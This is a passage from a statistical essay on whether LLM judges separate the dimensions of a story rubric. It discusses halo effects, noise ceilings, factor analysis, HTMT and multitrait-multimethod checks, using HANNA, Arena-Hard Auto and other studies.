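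The same calculation gives at most 21 per cent of stories for Bengali grammar and 33 per cent for Marathi. The surprising Marathi correlation of 0.78 between context awareness and grammar therefore depends on fewer than 1,000 stories.

A ceiling on the scores usually lowers correlations, because it hides differences among the better stories. Suppose a judge gives only two grades for each dimension, and 10 per cent of stories get the lower grade for grammar while half get the lower grade for creativity. Even if every story with the lower grade for grammar also gets the lower grade for creativity, the correlation is only 0.33. It can't be higher with these proportions, because at least 40 per cent of stories must get the lower grade for creativity but not for grammar.

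Selecting stories of similar quality has a related effect, which statisticians call range restriction. If two scores correlate at r in a varied set of stories, and a researcher keeps only a slice in which the first score has a fraction u of its original standard deviation, the correlation becomes:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If two dimensions have a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout, halving the spread of scores on one of them reduces a correlation of 0.7 to 0.44. As models get better and their stories all score 8 or 9, correlations between dimensions may fall for this reason alone, even if the judge is no better at telling the dimensions apart.

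A few broken stories can instead raise the correlation. If 3,000 stories have unrelated grammar and creativity scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing 30 of them with gibberish that scores six points lower on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.59, although 99 per cent of the stories are unchanged. This is real dependence, since gibberish is both ungrammatical and uncreative, but it doesn't show whether the judge can separate the two qualities in an ordinary story. Few of the Hindi stories can have failed this badly, because more than ten grammar scores of 3 or less would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.34, but milder failures could still have raised the correlation.

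Plotting the scores reveals most of these problems. Whole-number scores overlap in a scatter plot, so a table that counts the stories at each combination of scores is more useful. Patil and colleagues plotted each score separately and noticed that context awareness clustered around 7 and around 8 to 9, with few stories between. A correlation with such a score mostly compares two groups of stories, and the researcher could read some from each group to see how they differ.

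The next step is to recompute the correlation without the failed stories. Stories should be excluded for being empty, in the wrong language or stuck in a loop, not on the basis of their scores, because removing low-scoring stories restricts the range and by itself lowers the correlation. If the correlation drops from 0.7 to 0.2 without the failed stories, most of it came from the difference between broken stories and intact ones.

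### Models, prompts and length

Correlations can also come from differences between groups of stories. Pooling stories from several models mixes the story-level and model-level correlations. For context awareness and completeness in Hindi, the correlation was 0.35 at the story level and 0.97 at the model level. If scores within each of the eight Hindi models had the same spread and the same correlation of 0.35, pooling the stories would raise the correlation to about 0.47.

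In the HANNA dataset (Human-ANnotated NArratives), every model wrote a story for every prompt, so differences between models can be separated from differences between prompts. The dataset contains 1,056 stories, with one by a person and one by each of ten models for each of 96 prompts (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022, *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*). The models were weak by current standards, and the best was GPT-2. Three paid online raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The raters had a written description of each point on the scales and a human story for comparison.

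Chhun and colleagues took some care to prevent a halo effect. They told raters that a story's failure to match its prompt should lower only the relevance score, and added, "Do not rate 1 everywhere, or we will reject". They rejected work done in less than 30 seconds and asked raters to name the first character, to check that they had read the story. They also left the human stories out of the correlations because those stories scored far higher than the rest. Including them could have raised the correlations, as a group of broken stories could.

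They measured association mainly with Kendall's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of story pairs that have the same order on both criteria minus the share that have opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.62 means that 81 per cent of pairs have the same order on both criteria, and 0.16 means that 58 per cent do.

Chhun and colleagues calculated story-level correlations by comparing the ten model-written stories for each prompt, then averaging the results over the 96 prompts. The correlations averaged 0.41, ranging from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement. Correlations across the models' average scores were higher. The published averages give a correlation of about 0.58 between relevance and surprise across the ten models. Ranking the models by coherence or by engagement gives the same order, apart from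 one tie. They concluded that a model tends to be better or worse than others on every criterion at once.

The story-level correlations are computed across ten stories written from the same prompt, so a confusing prompt that spoils all ten can't contribute to them. But each of the ten stories is by a different model, so differences in the models' ability could account for part of even these correlations.

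To remove both influences, a researcher can adjust each score before computing the correlation:

adjusted score = score − model's average − prompt's average + average of all scores

The adjusted score measures how much better or worse a story is than expected from its model and prompt. One could make the same adjustment for prompts with Patil and colleagues' stories, because the model continued each opening three times.

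Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel stopped comparing stories within prompts in a later paper, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), and correlated scores across all the stories at once. They reasoned that two stories from the same prompt need not resemble each other, whereas two translations of the same sentence should. That may be a good reason not to use within-prompt comparisons when comparing automatic measures with human ratings, but it is still worthwhile to compare the pooled and adjusted figures when tracing the source of a correlation between dimensions.

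If the correlation nearly disappears after the scores are adjusted for model and prompt, most of it came from differences between models or prompts. Some models may be better writers, or the judge may like one model's style and give its stories extra points on everything. If the correlation remains, differences in average ability cannot be the whole cause. The judge may be responsible, or the qualities may depend on one another within a story.

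Length is another property that can affect several scores. In HANNA, simple text length had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with complexity, which made it one of the five best predictors of complexity among the 72 automatic measures that Chhun and colleagues tested. A partial correlation estimates what would remain of the correlation between two dimensions among stories of the same length:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₗr₂ₗ) / √[(1 − r₁ₗ²)(1 − r₂ₗ²)]

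Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two dimensions, and r₁ₗ and r₂ₗ are their correlations with length. If the dimensions correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.5 with length, the partial correlation is 0.47.

Controlling for length can remove real dependence as well as bias, because a story needs some length to have a complete plot. A lower partial correlation therefore does not prove that the judge was biased towards long stories. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example from a set of science answers, each built to include some of ten points. The number of sentences in an answer correlated at 0.63 with the number of points it contained, so a judge who gave longer answers higher scores would often have been right. It is best to report the correlation both with and without the control.

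### How noise limits a correlation

Random error in the scores puts an upper limit on how strongly they can correlate. If the errors on two dimensions are unrelated to each other and to the true qualities, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance. If the true qualities correlate at ρ, and the reliabilities of the two scores are rel₁ and rel₂, the observed correlation is:

r = ρ√(rel₁ × rel₂)

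Since ρ cannot exceed 1, r cannot exceed √(rel₁ × rel₂) if the errors are independent. Two scores that each have a reliability of 0.5, for example, cannot then correlate above 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same thing. A higher correlation means that the errors are not independent or that the reliability estimates are too low.

Chhun and colleagues estimated how reliable the average of three ratings is for each criterion, so HANNA is a good dataset for trying this check.

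| Criterion | What the raters scored | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the story matches its prompt | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 |
| Coherence | How much the story makes sense | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 |
| Empathy | How well the rater understood the characters' emotions | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 |
| Surprise | How surprising the ending was | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 |
| Engagement | How much the rater engaged with the story | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 |
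| Complexity | How elaborate the story is | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 |

For coherence and engagement, the limit is √(0.29 × 0.46), or 0.37, but the reported Kendall correlation is 0.62. Using the upper ends of both intervals, 0.48 and 0.55, raises the limit only to 0.51. Chhun and colleagues did not make this comparison, which leads to a different reading of their data.

More than one pair exceeds its limit. Across all fifteen pairs of criteria, the limits average 0.39 and the Kendall correlations average 0.41. On average, then, the criteria correlate about as strongly as they could with independent errors if all six measured a single quality. But relevance and surprise are unlikely to measure the same quality, because their correlation of 0.16 is well below their limit of 0.37. A more likely explanation is that the errors are related.

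In HANNA, the same three people scored a story on all six criteria. If one of them loves a story that the other two find dull, that person may give it higher scores for both coherence and engagement. This enthusiasm counts as error in the reliability estimate because the other raters don't share it. But it raises the story's average on both criteria, so it adds to the correlation between them.

In one example from the paper, three raters scored a human-written story about an exterminator who must fight every creature he killed. They gave it 5, 2 and 4 for coherence, and 4, 2 and 4 for engagement. The raters disagreed widely, but each gave similar scores on these two criteria. Their scores for empathy (1, 3 and 3) and complexity (1, 3 and 4) followed a different pattern, so whatever affected coherence and engagement did not affect every criterion.

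It is possible to estimate how closely the errors must be related. If they correlate at c, the formula becomes:

r = ρ√(rel₁ × rel₂) + c√[(1 − rel₁)(1 − rel₂)]

For coherence and engagement, the second square root is 0.62. Even if the two criteria measured exactly the same quality (ρ = 1), their errors would have to correlate at about 0.41 to produce an observed correlation of 0.62. If the true qualities are less closely related, the errors must correlate more strongly.

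Several features of the data make these figures approximate:

- **The type of correlation.** The limit applies to the ordinary correlation r, and the 0.62 is a Kendall correlation, which is usually lower. If the scores followed bell curves, a Kendall correlation of 0.62 would correspond to an r of about 0.83, which would make the excess larger. HANNA's ratings are public, so anyone can replace this conversion with an exact calculation.
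- **The raters.** Three people gave more than 78 per cent of the ratings and others gave the rest, so the raters varied from story to story. The reliability estimates assume that the raters are a random sample, and they could be inaccurate if the regular and occasional raters behaved differently.
- **The set of stories.** The correlations compare model-written stories within each prompt, while the reliabilities appear to cover the whole dataset, including the much better human stories. Reliability within a prompt is probably lower, because the stories differ less, and this would lower the limit further.

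The first and last of these suggest that the calculation understates the problem, while the effect of the raters could go either way.

Related errors can have causes other than a halo effect. Some raters are more lenient than others, and a story that gets two lenient raters will have higher averages on all six criteria, even if neither rater formed any particular impression of it. A researcher who knows who gave each score can remove this effect by subtracting each rater's average on each criterion before repeating the check. Readers may also understand a story differently. One who catches a clue that the others miss may find the plot more coherent and therefore more engaging. The coherence and engagement scores would then be related through that reader's experience of the story, without one score having influenced the other.

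### Are HANNA's criteria distinct?

Chhun and colleagues concluded from the "moderate to weak correlations" that their criteria cover distinct aspects of storytelling and cannot be reduced to fewer. In their abstract, they call the criteria "orthogonal", which normally means uncorrelated. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of why evaluations of AI fiction conflict, still lists "orthogonal human evaluation criteria" among the dataset's strengths.

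The low reliabilities undermine this argument. With scores this noisy, we would expect six criteria that measured the same thing to correlate at about 0.4 if their errors were independent. The correlations therefore can't show that the criteria are distinct, nor can they show that the criteria are redundant, because an unknown part of each correlation comes from related errors.

Relevance seems the most separate criterion, since it had the weakest correlations with the others. Chhun and colleagues point out that an excellent story can have nothing to do with its prompt. But relevance was also the criterion they had explicitly told raters to judge separately, which may have weakened its correlations. The definitions of surprise and coherence overlap. The lowest surprise score is for an ending that is completely obvious or "doesn't make any sense at all", so a careful rater would have to give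 some incoherent stories low scores on both.

In their more cautious 2024 paper, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel describe the criteria as "mostly orthogonal but not completely independent". They suggest that the correlations may arise because raters generally favour stories with better formal qualities, such as vocabulary and grammar. This would be a halo effect in which one feature affects the other scores, but they do not test the hypothesis.

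### Which reliability to use

The limit on a correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used to calculate it, and some common estimates are unsuitable. One is the agreement between repeated scores that the same language model gives each story. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel measured this for Beluga-13B and found reliabilities of 0.93 for coherence and 0.91 for engagement. These would set the limit at 0.92, and almost any correlation would fall below it.

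Repeated scoring with the same prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates its reply, as Zhu points out, so a mistake that recurs on every run counts as reliable. Changing the wording of the instructions or using a different judge is a harder test.

Internal consistency is another poor choice. Researchers calculate this measure of reliability from how strongly a rubric's items correlate with one another. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 of the science answers for their ten points, and could use its verdicts on 180. Those verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522, while the correct verdicts had 0.523. The figure therefore reflected the answers at least as much as the judge.

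The judge got 4.7 per cent of its verdicts wrong. If these errors had been independent, internal consistency would have dropped to about 0.47. It stayed at 0.52 because the errors clustered, with several on some answers and none on others. The check is meant to detect errors that recur across rubric items, but here those errors raised the estimate of reliability. If a researcher used internal consistency to set the limit, the errors would raise the limit too.

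Reliability also depends on the stories. In Zhu's simulations, the internal consistency of a judge with the same error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A reliability calculated from varied stories will therefore put too high a limit on the correlation for similar ones. Both the reliability and the correlation should be calculated from the same stories, after the same adjustments for model and prompt.

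If no estimate of reliability is available, a researcher can calculate how reliable the scores would have to be to produce the observed correlation. For context awareness and grammar to correlate at 0.78 in Marathi with independent errors, the product of their reliabilities must be at least 0.61, which is what it would be if, for example, each were 0.78. Such high reliability would be hard to achieve for grammar, because at least two-thirds of the stories scored 9 and an error of one point is twice the standard deviation.

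### Judges who pass every check

A correlation can pass all four checks and still come mainly from the judge. For example, completeness and fluency scores correlated at 0.72 for both of the invented judges, although one judge had no general impression and the other had a strong one. Neither correlation involves an overall score. If we also suppose that the scores vary widely and that all the stories have the same length, model and prompt, both correlations pass.

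If each judge scores the stories again and forms the same impressions, only the noise changes. The reliability is then 0.80 for the first judge and 0.93 for the second, the one with the halo effect. Both values are above the correlation of 0.72, so both judges pass, the second more easily. If the researcher instead estimates reliability from other judges whose impressions are unrelated, the second judge's reliability is only 0.35, and the correlation of 0.72 is far above that limit.

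Even this stricter version cannot detect an impression that all the judges share, because their agreement will count as reliability.

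## What factor analysis of one judge's scores can show

The checks so far take the dimensions two at a time. Five dimensions have ten correlations and ten dimensions have 45, so patterns soon become hard to see in a list. Factor analysis uses all the correlations together to find how few hidden variables, called factors, would be enough to reproduce them.

### One hidden variable behind five scores

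In the simplest version, a single factor lies behind every score:

score on dimension j = λⱼF + uⱼ

Here F is the hidden variable, or factor, with one value for each story. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the factor affects dimension j. The remainder uⱼ contains noise and anything particular to that dimension. F and the scores on each dimension have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The remainders are uncorrelated with F and with one another, so two dimensions can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. To fit the model, a program finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

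If every pair of five dimensions correlates at 0.6, a single factor with a loading of √0.6 (about 0.77) for each dimension reproduces all ten correlations exactly. The factor accounts for 60 per cent of the variance of each score.

Researchers often report eigenvalues as well. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the scores can have if the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance for such a sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this example, the best sum gives all five dimensions the same weight, 1/√5. Its variance is (5 + 20 × 0.6)/5, or 3.4, and the other four eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The eigenvalues add up to the number of dimensions, 5, so the first accounts for 3.4/5, or 68 per cent, of the total variance.

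The 68 per cent is higher than the 60 per cent because the weighted sum also contains each dimension's remainder. For the same reason, the first eigenvalue represents 20 per cent of the variance even when the five dimensions are unrelated.

### Choosing the number of factors

A judge's scores can have a large first eigenvalue even when they reflect more than one factor. For example, a judge might score two sets of stories on grammar, spelling, plot and character. In one set, all six correlations between the scores are 0.4. In the other, grammar and spelling correlate at 0.8, as do plot and character, and the remaining four correlations are 0.2. The first eigenvalue is 2.2 in both sets, or 55 per cent of the variance. But the second eigenvalue is 0.6 in the set with equal correlations and 1.4 in the other, where the judge seems to separate language from storytelling.

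Chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. With 50 stories and five dimensions of random numbers, the largest is typically about 1.4. The common rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single dimension, can therefore keep factors that reflect only chance. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many tables of random numbers, with as many stories and dimensions as the real table, and computing their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the average first eigenvalue of the random tables, then compares the second with the average second eigenvalue, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails. A stricter version uses the 95th percentile instead of the average.

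A short rubric also limits how many factors the analysis can find. Five scores provide only ten correlations. A two-factor model has nine adjustable numbers, but a three-factor model has twelve, which is more than ten correlations can determine. So even if a judge separates all five dimensions fairly well, the analysis cannot identify five factors from five correlated scores. Patil and colleagues' preprint provides even less data for factor analysis, because it reports only four of the fifteen correlations for each language.

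### Several questions for each dimension

A researcher can get round this limit by having the judge answer several questions (items) about each dimension. For completeness, the items might be whether the hero solves the main problem, whether the reader learns what happened to the other characters, and whether the last scene comes to an end. Three items for each of five dimensions give 15 scores and 105 correlations, enough to compare three models.

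| Model | What lies behind the 15 scores | Adjustable loadings and correlations |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | One hidden variable for everything | 15 |
| Correlated factors | One hidden variable for each dimension, and these may correlate | 25 |
| Bifactor | A general factor for everything, plus a separate factor for each dimension, all unrelated to one another | 30 |

If the one-factor model fits about as well as the others, the scores provide little evidence that the judge separated the dimensions. If the correlated-factor model fits clearly better, the judge separated them to some extent, and the model estimates how strongly they correlate after removing item noise. The bifactor model divides each score into a general part and a part specific to its dimension. It tends to fit well simply because it has the most adjustable parameters.

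Researchers who study organisations often compare their model with a simpler one. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed articles in three journals from 2013 to 2016. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 43 of the 73 studies that assessed discriminant validity compared their model with one that had fewer factors. Every study in the review treated discriminant validity as a yes-or-no question rather than a matter of degree.

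Merging two factors assumes that they correlate perfectly. With thousands of stories, a program can easily tell a correlation of 0.97 from one of 1, so a comparison of the models will favor separate factors even when the dimensions are nearly interchangeable. The estimated correlation is therefore more informative than which model fits better. By Rönkkö and Cho's definition, two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough for people to regard them as measuring different things.

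They also warn against treating a factor model as the definition of validity. The usual correlated-factor model allows each item to load on only one factor, but many items belong partly to two. For example, "The sentences are easy to follow" concerns both fluency and grammar. If the model omits such an overlap, it can overestimate the correlation between the factors and make the dimensions look less distinct than they are.

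### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is a simpler measure, which a researcher can work out from the item correlations without fitting a model. It compares how strongly items from different dimensions correlate with how strongly items from the same dimension do:

HTMT = (average correlation between items of different dimensions) / √(average correlation within dimension 1 × average correlation within dimension 2)

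Suppose a judge answers three questions about fluency and three about completeness. The fluency items correlate with one another at 0.78 on average, the completeness items at 0.74, and items from different dimensions at 0.66. The ratio of the between-dimension correlation to the geometric mean of the two within-dimension correlations is 0.66/√(0.78 × 0.74), or 0.87.

The result is an estimate of the correlation between fluency and completeness without the noise in the items. Researchers usually take a value above 0.85 as a sign that two dimensions are not distinct, or above 0.90 if they expect the dimensions to be closely related. Here the value falls between these cutoffs, which is a good reason to report the number itself. The ratio assumes that all the items of a dimension reflect it equally well. *HTMT2* presents a version that relaxes this assumption.

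The same figures give a rough idea of what a bifactor model would find. If the general factor affects all the items equally, it accounts for 66 per cent of each item's variance. The fluency factor accounts for another 12 per cent of each fluency item's variance, because fluency items correlate at 0.78 with each other but at 0.66 with other items. Averaging the three fluency items cancels some of the noise. The resulting score is very reliable, with only about 9 per cent of its variance due to noise, but about 77 per cent comes from the general factor and only 14 per cent is specific to fluency.

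With only one score for each dimension, there are no correlations within a dimension, so the ratio has no denominator. Repeating the same prompt does not solve this, because the items need to be different questions about the same quality. Three runs of one fluency question might correlate at 0.95, since they differ only in the randomness of the model's replies. If repeated completeness scores also correlated at 0.95 and the correlation between the two dimensions stayed at 0.66, the ratio would be 0.66/0.95, or 0.69. The pair would now pass both tests, although the judge had not changed.

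### Five criteria that behave like one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to Arena-Hard Auto, which tests chatbots on 500 difficult requests that people had typed into the comparison site Chatbot Arena. For each request, a judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and decides which is better. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

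Each judge compared the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave a brief reason for each comparison. It then considered how much weight each criterion deserved for that request, and gave an overall verdict. The prompt included instructions not to mix the criteria. For instance, the completeness of an answer was to have no bearing on its correctness. The judge gave all five comparisons and the overall verdict in one reply, which Feuer and colleagues turned into six scores from 1 to 5.

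Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges, in the setting for which Feuer and colleagues report correlations. They call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. The factor loadings were consistent with this, with most judges' scores loading heavily on factors meant for other criteria.

The correlations are surprisingly high, especially for criteria such as completeness and conciseness, which one might expect to conflict. But Feuer and colleagues do not say whether they computed them across single comparisons or across the models' average scores. The models in this setting ranged from a 2022 model with 125 million parameters to a version of GPT-4. Average scores for such a mixed group would correlate strongly even if the judge were excellent. The definitions also overlapped in places.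 For both correctness and conciseness, judges read that short answers typically score higher.

Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the scores on the five criteria predicted each judge's overall verdict. They fitted a weighted sum of the five scores, then a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. The second formula explained only two to four percentage points more of the variance in the verdicts and left much of it unexplained.

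| Judge | Variance in the verdict that the criteria left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Scores on five criteria can correlate strongly with one another and still predict the verdict poorly, because five nearly identical scores contain little more information than one. If the criteria correlate at 0.93 with each other and each correlates at r with the verdict, together they explain 5r²/(1 + 4 × 0.93) of the verdict's variance, or about 1.06r². With r at 0.31, a single criterion explains 9.6 per cent and all five explain 10.2 per cent. Most of the variance can then come from something outside the rubric, or from noise.

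Different weights for different requests are not enough to explain the gap. If the criteria correlated at 0.93 in single comparisons, any two weighted averages of them would be nearly the same. Changing the weights could then explain less than 15 per cent of the variance in the verdict, assuming the criteria varied equally and no weight was negative. Changing the weights could explain more if the criteria correlated this strongly only in the models' averages, but that would weaken the evidence for factor collapse.

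Some of the unexplained variance arises because Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" when they could not extract a score from the judge's reply. This happened with about 13 to 17 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the first two settings. These failures cannot be the whole cause, because extraction failed for less than 1 per cent of QwQ-32B's scores in a setting where about 60 per cent of the variance in its verdicts was unexplained.

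When Arena-Hard Auto converted the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess, the noise almost disappeared, and the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. Ratings combine hundreds of comparisons, so much of the noise in single verdicts cancels out. A stable ranking of models is therefore weak evidence that a judge followed the rubric in any one case.

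### An index that combines consistency and separation

Feuer and colleagues also propose a single index of psychometric validity. It is the average of three parts: internal consistency, a measure of how clearly each criterion loads on its own factor, and 1 minus the average HTMT. Higher consistency can therefore offset poorer separation of the criteria, and vice versa. If the loading measure is the same, a judge with a consistency of 0.95 and an HTMT of 0.95 gets the same index as a judge with 0.50 for both, even though the first is much more consistent but hardly separates the criteria. Reporting the parts separately would be clearer.

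The items in this index are requests, so the correctness items are a model's correctness scores on different requests. This avoids the problem of repeated prompts, but the scores also reflect the models' ability. If models that give correct answers also write well, the HTMT between correctness and style will be high even if the judge separates the two carefully. Zhu notes that higher internal consistency on the same requests need not mean a more accurate judge, because clustered errors can also raise it.

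The judges compared answers to general requests, not fiction, on criteria that included safety and factual correctness but not plot or character. The study shows that a judge can give almost interchangeable scores even when explicitly told to keep the criteria apart, but its correlations don't estimate what a story rubric would produce. Scoring the criteria one at a time left the ranking of the models largely intact but changed the absolute scores considerably.

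### Judges whose scores separate more than people's

A model judge does not always produce strongly correlated scores. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback that language models wrote on computer science assignments, using a rubric with 16 dimensions: six for content (such as specificity and tone), seven for the kind of advice, and three for false or contradictory statements. Several dimensions correlated positively in the human ratings, but most correlations were close to zero in the ratings by a version of GPT-4.1 that Qian and colleagues had trained on human scores. They attribute the difference to a halo effect in people and a more mechanical use of the rubric by the model.

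The comparison is suggestive, but people rated 200 pieces of feedback and the model rated a different set of 2,000, so differences between the texts could explain part of the result. The three human raters also appear to have divided most of the 200 between them, and if one was more lenient than the others, that would raise the correlations in the human scores.

The model's content scores were also close to the maximum. Each content dimension ran from 0 to 2, and feedback by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.38 per cent of the available points. At most about one in 80 of those ratings can have been below 2, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. Finally, the model agreed with people only modestly on content, at 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Inaccurate scores can have low correlations even if the model can't tell the dimensions apart.

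Choosing the number of factors also takes judgement. Keeping only factors with eigenvalues above 1 gave four for the human ratings and six for the model's. Qian and colleagues used five for both, partly because the eigenvalues levelled off after the fifth and partly to make the results comparable.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison, in which people and models scored the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The models scored each criterion in a separate request. To see whether a judge separated the criteria, Haldar and colleagues measured how well its scores on one criterion agreed with its scores on another, again with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as chance. Average agreement was 0.45 for paid online workers, 0.05 for experts,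 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5.

On this measure, the models resembled the experts much more than the online workers. But agreement also falls when one criterion has higher scores than another, even if both rank the summaries in the same order. For example, Gemma 3's fluency scores had an agreement of −0.38 with the experts' but a rank correlation of +0.25, because Gemma 3 gave much lower scores. So the low averages don't show that the criteria were uncorrelated.

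The models also grouped the criteria differently. Gemma 3's closest pair was coherence and fluency, at 0.53, while the experts' value for that pair was −0.17. A judge can give clearly different scores for two criteria without distinguishing them as an expert would.

### The same correlations from two different judges

In the two-case model, one invented judge has no general impression and the other has a strong halo effect, but both produce a correlation of 0.72. If every pair of five dimensions correlates at 0.72, the first eigenvalue is 3.88, or 78 per cent of the variance, and parallel analysis of a reasonably large sample will keep one factor. The result is the same for both judges because the analysis uses only the correlations, which are identical.

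Several items for each dimension give the researcher more correlations to work with, but different judges can still match on all of them.

| | Real dependence | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an item's variance from true quality | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share from the judge's impression | 0 | 0.60 |
| Share from noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True correlation between the qualities | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between items of the same dimension | 0.80 | 0.80 |
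| Correlation between items of different dimensions | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HTMT | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Every factor model will fit these two sets of scores equally well. A bifactor model will assign 72 per cent of each item's variance to the general factor in both cases. That factor is what the stories' qualities have in common if the dependence is real, but with the halo effect, five-sixths of its variance comes from the judge's impression.

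Zhu explains that when one judge scores every story from one prompt, only the stories and items vary. The judge's effects are therefore mixed with the differences between stories and items, and no calculation on the same scores can separate them. A single factor shows that the scores are largely redundant, but not whether the stories or the judge caused the redundancy.

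## Comparing several judges on the same stories

If two judges score the same stories, a researcher can check whether one judge's creativity scores correlate more strongly with the other's creativity scores than with the other's grammar scores. Patil and colleagues already have suitable data for this check, because both GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B scored their stories.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

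Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this comparison into a general procedure for testing psychological measures. A researcher measures several traits by several methods, then correlates every score with every other. For a story rubric, the traits are the dimensions and the methods are the judges. Two judges and five dimensions give ten scores per story and 45 correlations, which fall into three groups.

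| Scores compared | Number of correlations | What can raise the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different dimensions, same judge | 20 | Real dependence and that judge's halo effect |
| Same dimension, different judges | 5 | The true quality and any impression the judges share |
| Different dimensions, different judges | 20 | Real dependence and any impression the judges share |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria. In terms of judges and dimensions, they are:

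1. Two judges' scores for the same dimension should correlate well above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between either of those scores and the other judge's score for a different dimension.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by the same judge.
4. The pattern should be the same throughout the matrix. If grammar and fluency are the closest pair for one judge, they should be the closest pair for the other judge, and across judges too.

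The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought the second might seem too obvious to mention, but found that published measures often failed it. Ratings by people did especially poorly on the third. In Chi's large 1937 study of the halo effect, different traits rated by the same person generally correlated more strongly than the same trait rated by different people.

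In one of their examples, from a study by Mayo, peers rated 166 people for intelligence and effort, and the two ratings correlated at 0.66. Objective measures of the same two qualities, which need no rater, correlated at only 0.10. Campbell and Fiske saw a considerable halo effect in the ratings. The intelligence ratings also failed the second criterion, because they correlated at 0.46 with both the objective measure of intelligence and the objective measure of effort. The effort ratings did a little better, correlating at 0.40 with the objective measure of effort and 0.29 with that of intelligence.

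### A second judge for the two invented cases

The matrix distinguishes the two invented cases in which completeness and fluency scores correlate at 0.72. Suppose a second judge is identical to the first, except that the two judges' general impressions of a story are unrelated. As before, a² is the share of a score's variance that comes from true quality, b² is the share from the judge's impression, and ρ is the true correlation between completeness and fluency. The two judges' scores for the same dimension then share only the true quality, so they correlate at a². Their scores for different dimensions correlate at a²ρ.

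| Scores compared | Real dependence | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different dimensions, same judge | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Same dimension, different judges | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Different dimensions, different judges | 0.72 | 0.14 |

If the dependence is real, the correlation between completeness and fluency is the same whether one judge or two provided the scores. With the halo effect, it falls from 0.72 to 0.14 when the scores come from different judges. The halo case also fails the third criterion, because 0.35 is well below 0.72.

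The researcher can also calculate the hidden values. In the halo case, a² is 0.35, ρ is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40, and b² is 0.72 − 0.14 = 0.58. A sample of 200 stories would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 would run from 0.22 to 0.47, far below 0.80.

Noise in one judge's scores can make another judge seem to show a halo effect. Suppose the dependence is real and neither judge forms a general impression, but true quality accounts for only 40 per cent of the variance in the second judge's scores. The judges' scores for the same dimension then correlate at √(0.80 × 0.40), or 0.57, and their scores for different dimensions at 0.51. The first judge's own scores for different dimensions still correlate at 0.72, so that judge fails the third criterion.

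Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend asking several questions about each trait, fitting a factor model, and applying the criteria to the correlations between the factors, which are free of the questions' noise. They also use statistical tests instead of judging the correlations by eye. A more ambitious model has a separate factor for every trait and every method. This model is closest to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind, but Marsh and colleagues warn that fitting it often gives no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on artificial data built to fit it.

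### When the judges share an impression

Two language models may have learned from much of the same text and from similar human feedback, so their impressions of a story are unlikely to be independent. If the impressions correlate at c, the two kinds of correlation across judges become:

same dimension: a² + cb²

different dimensions: a²ρ + cb²

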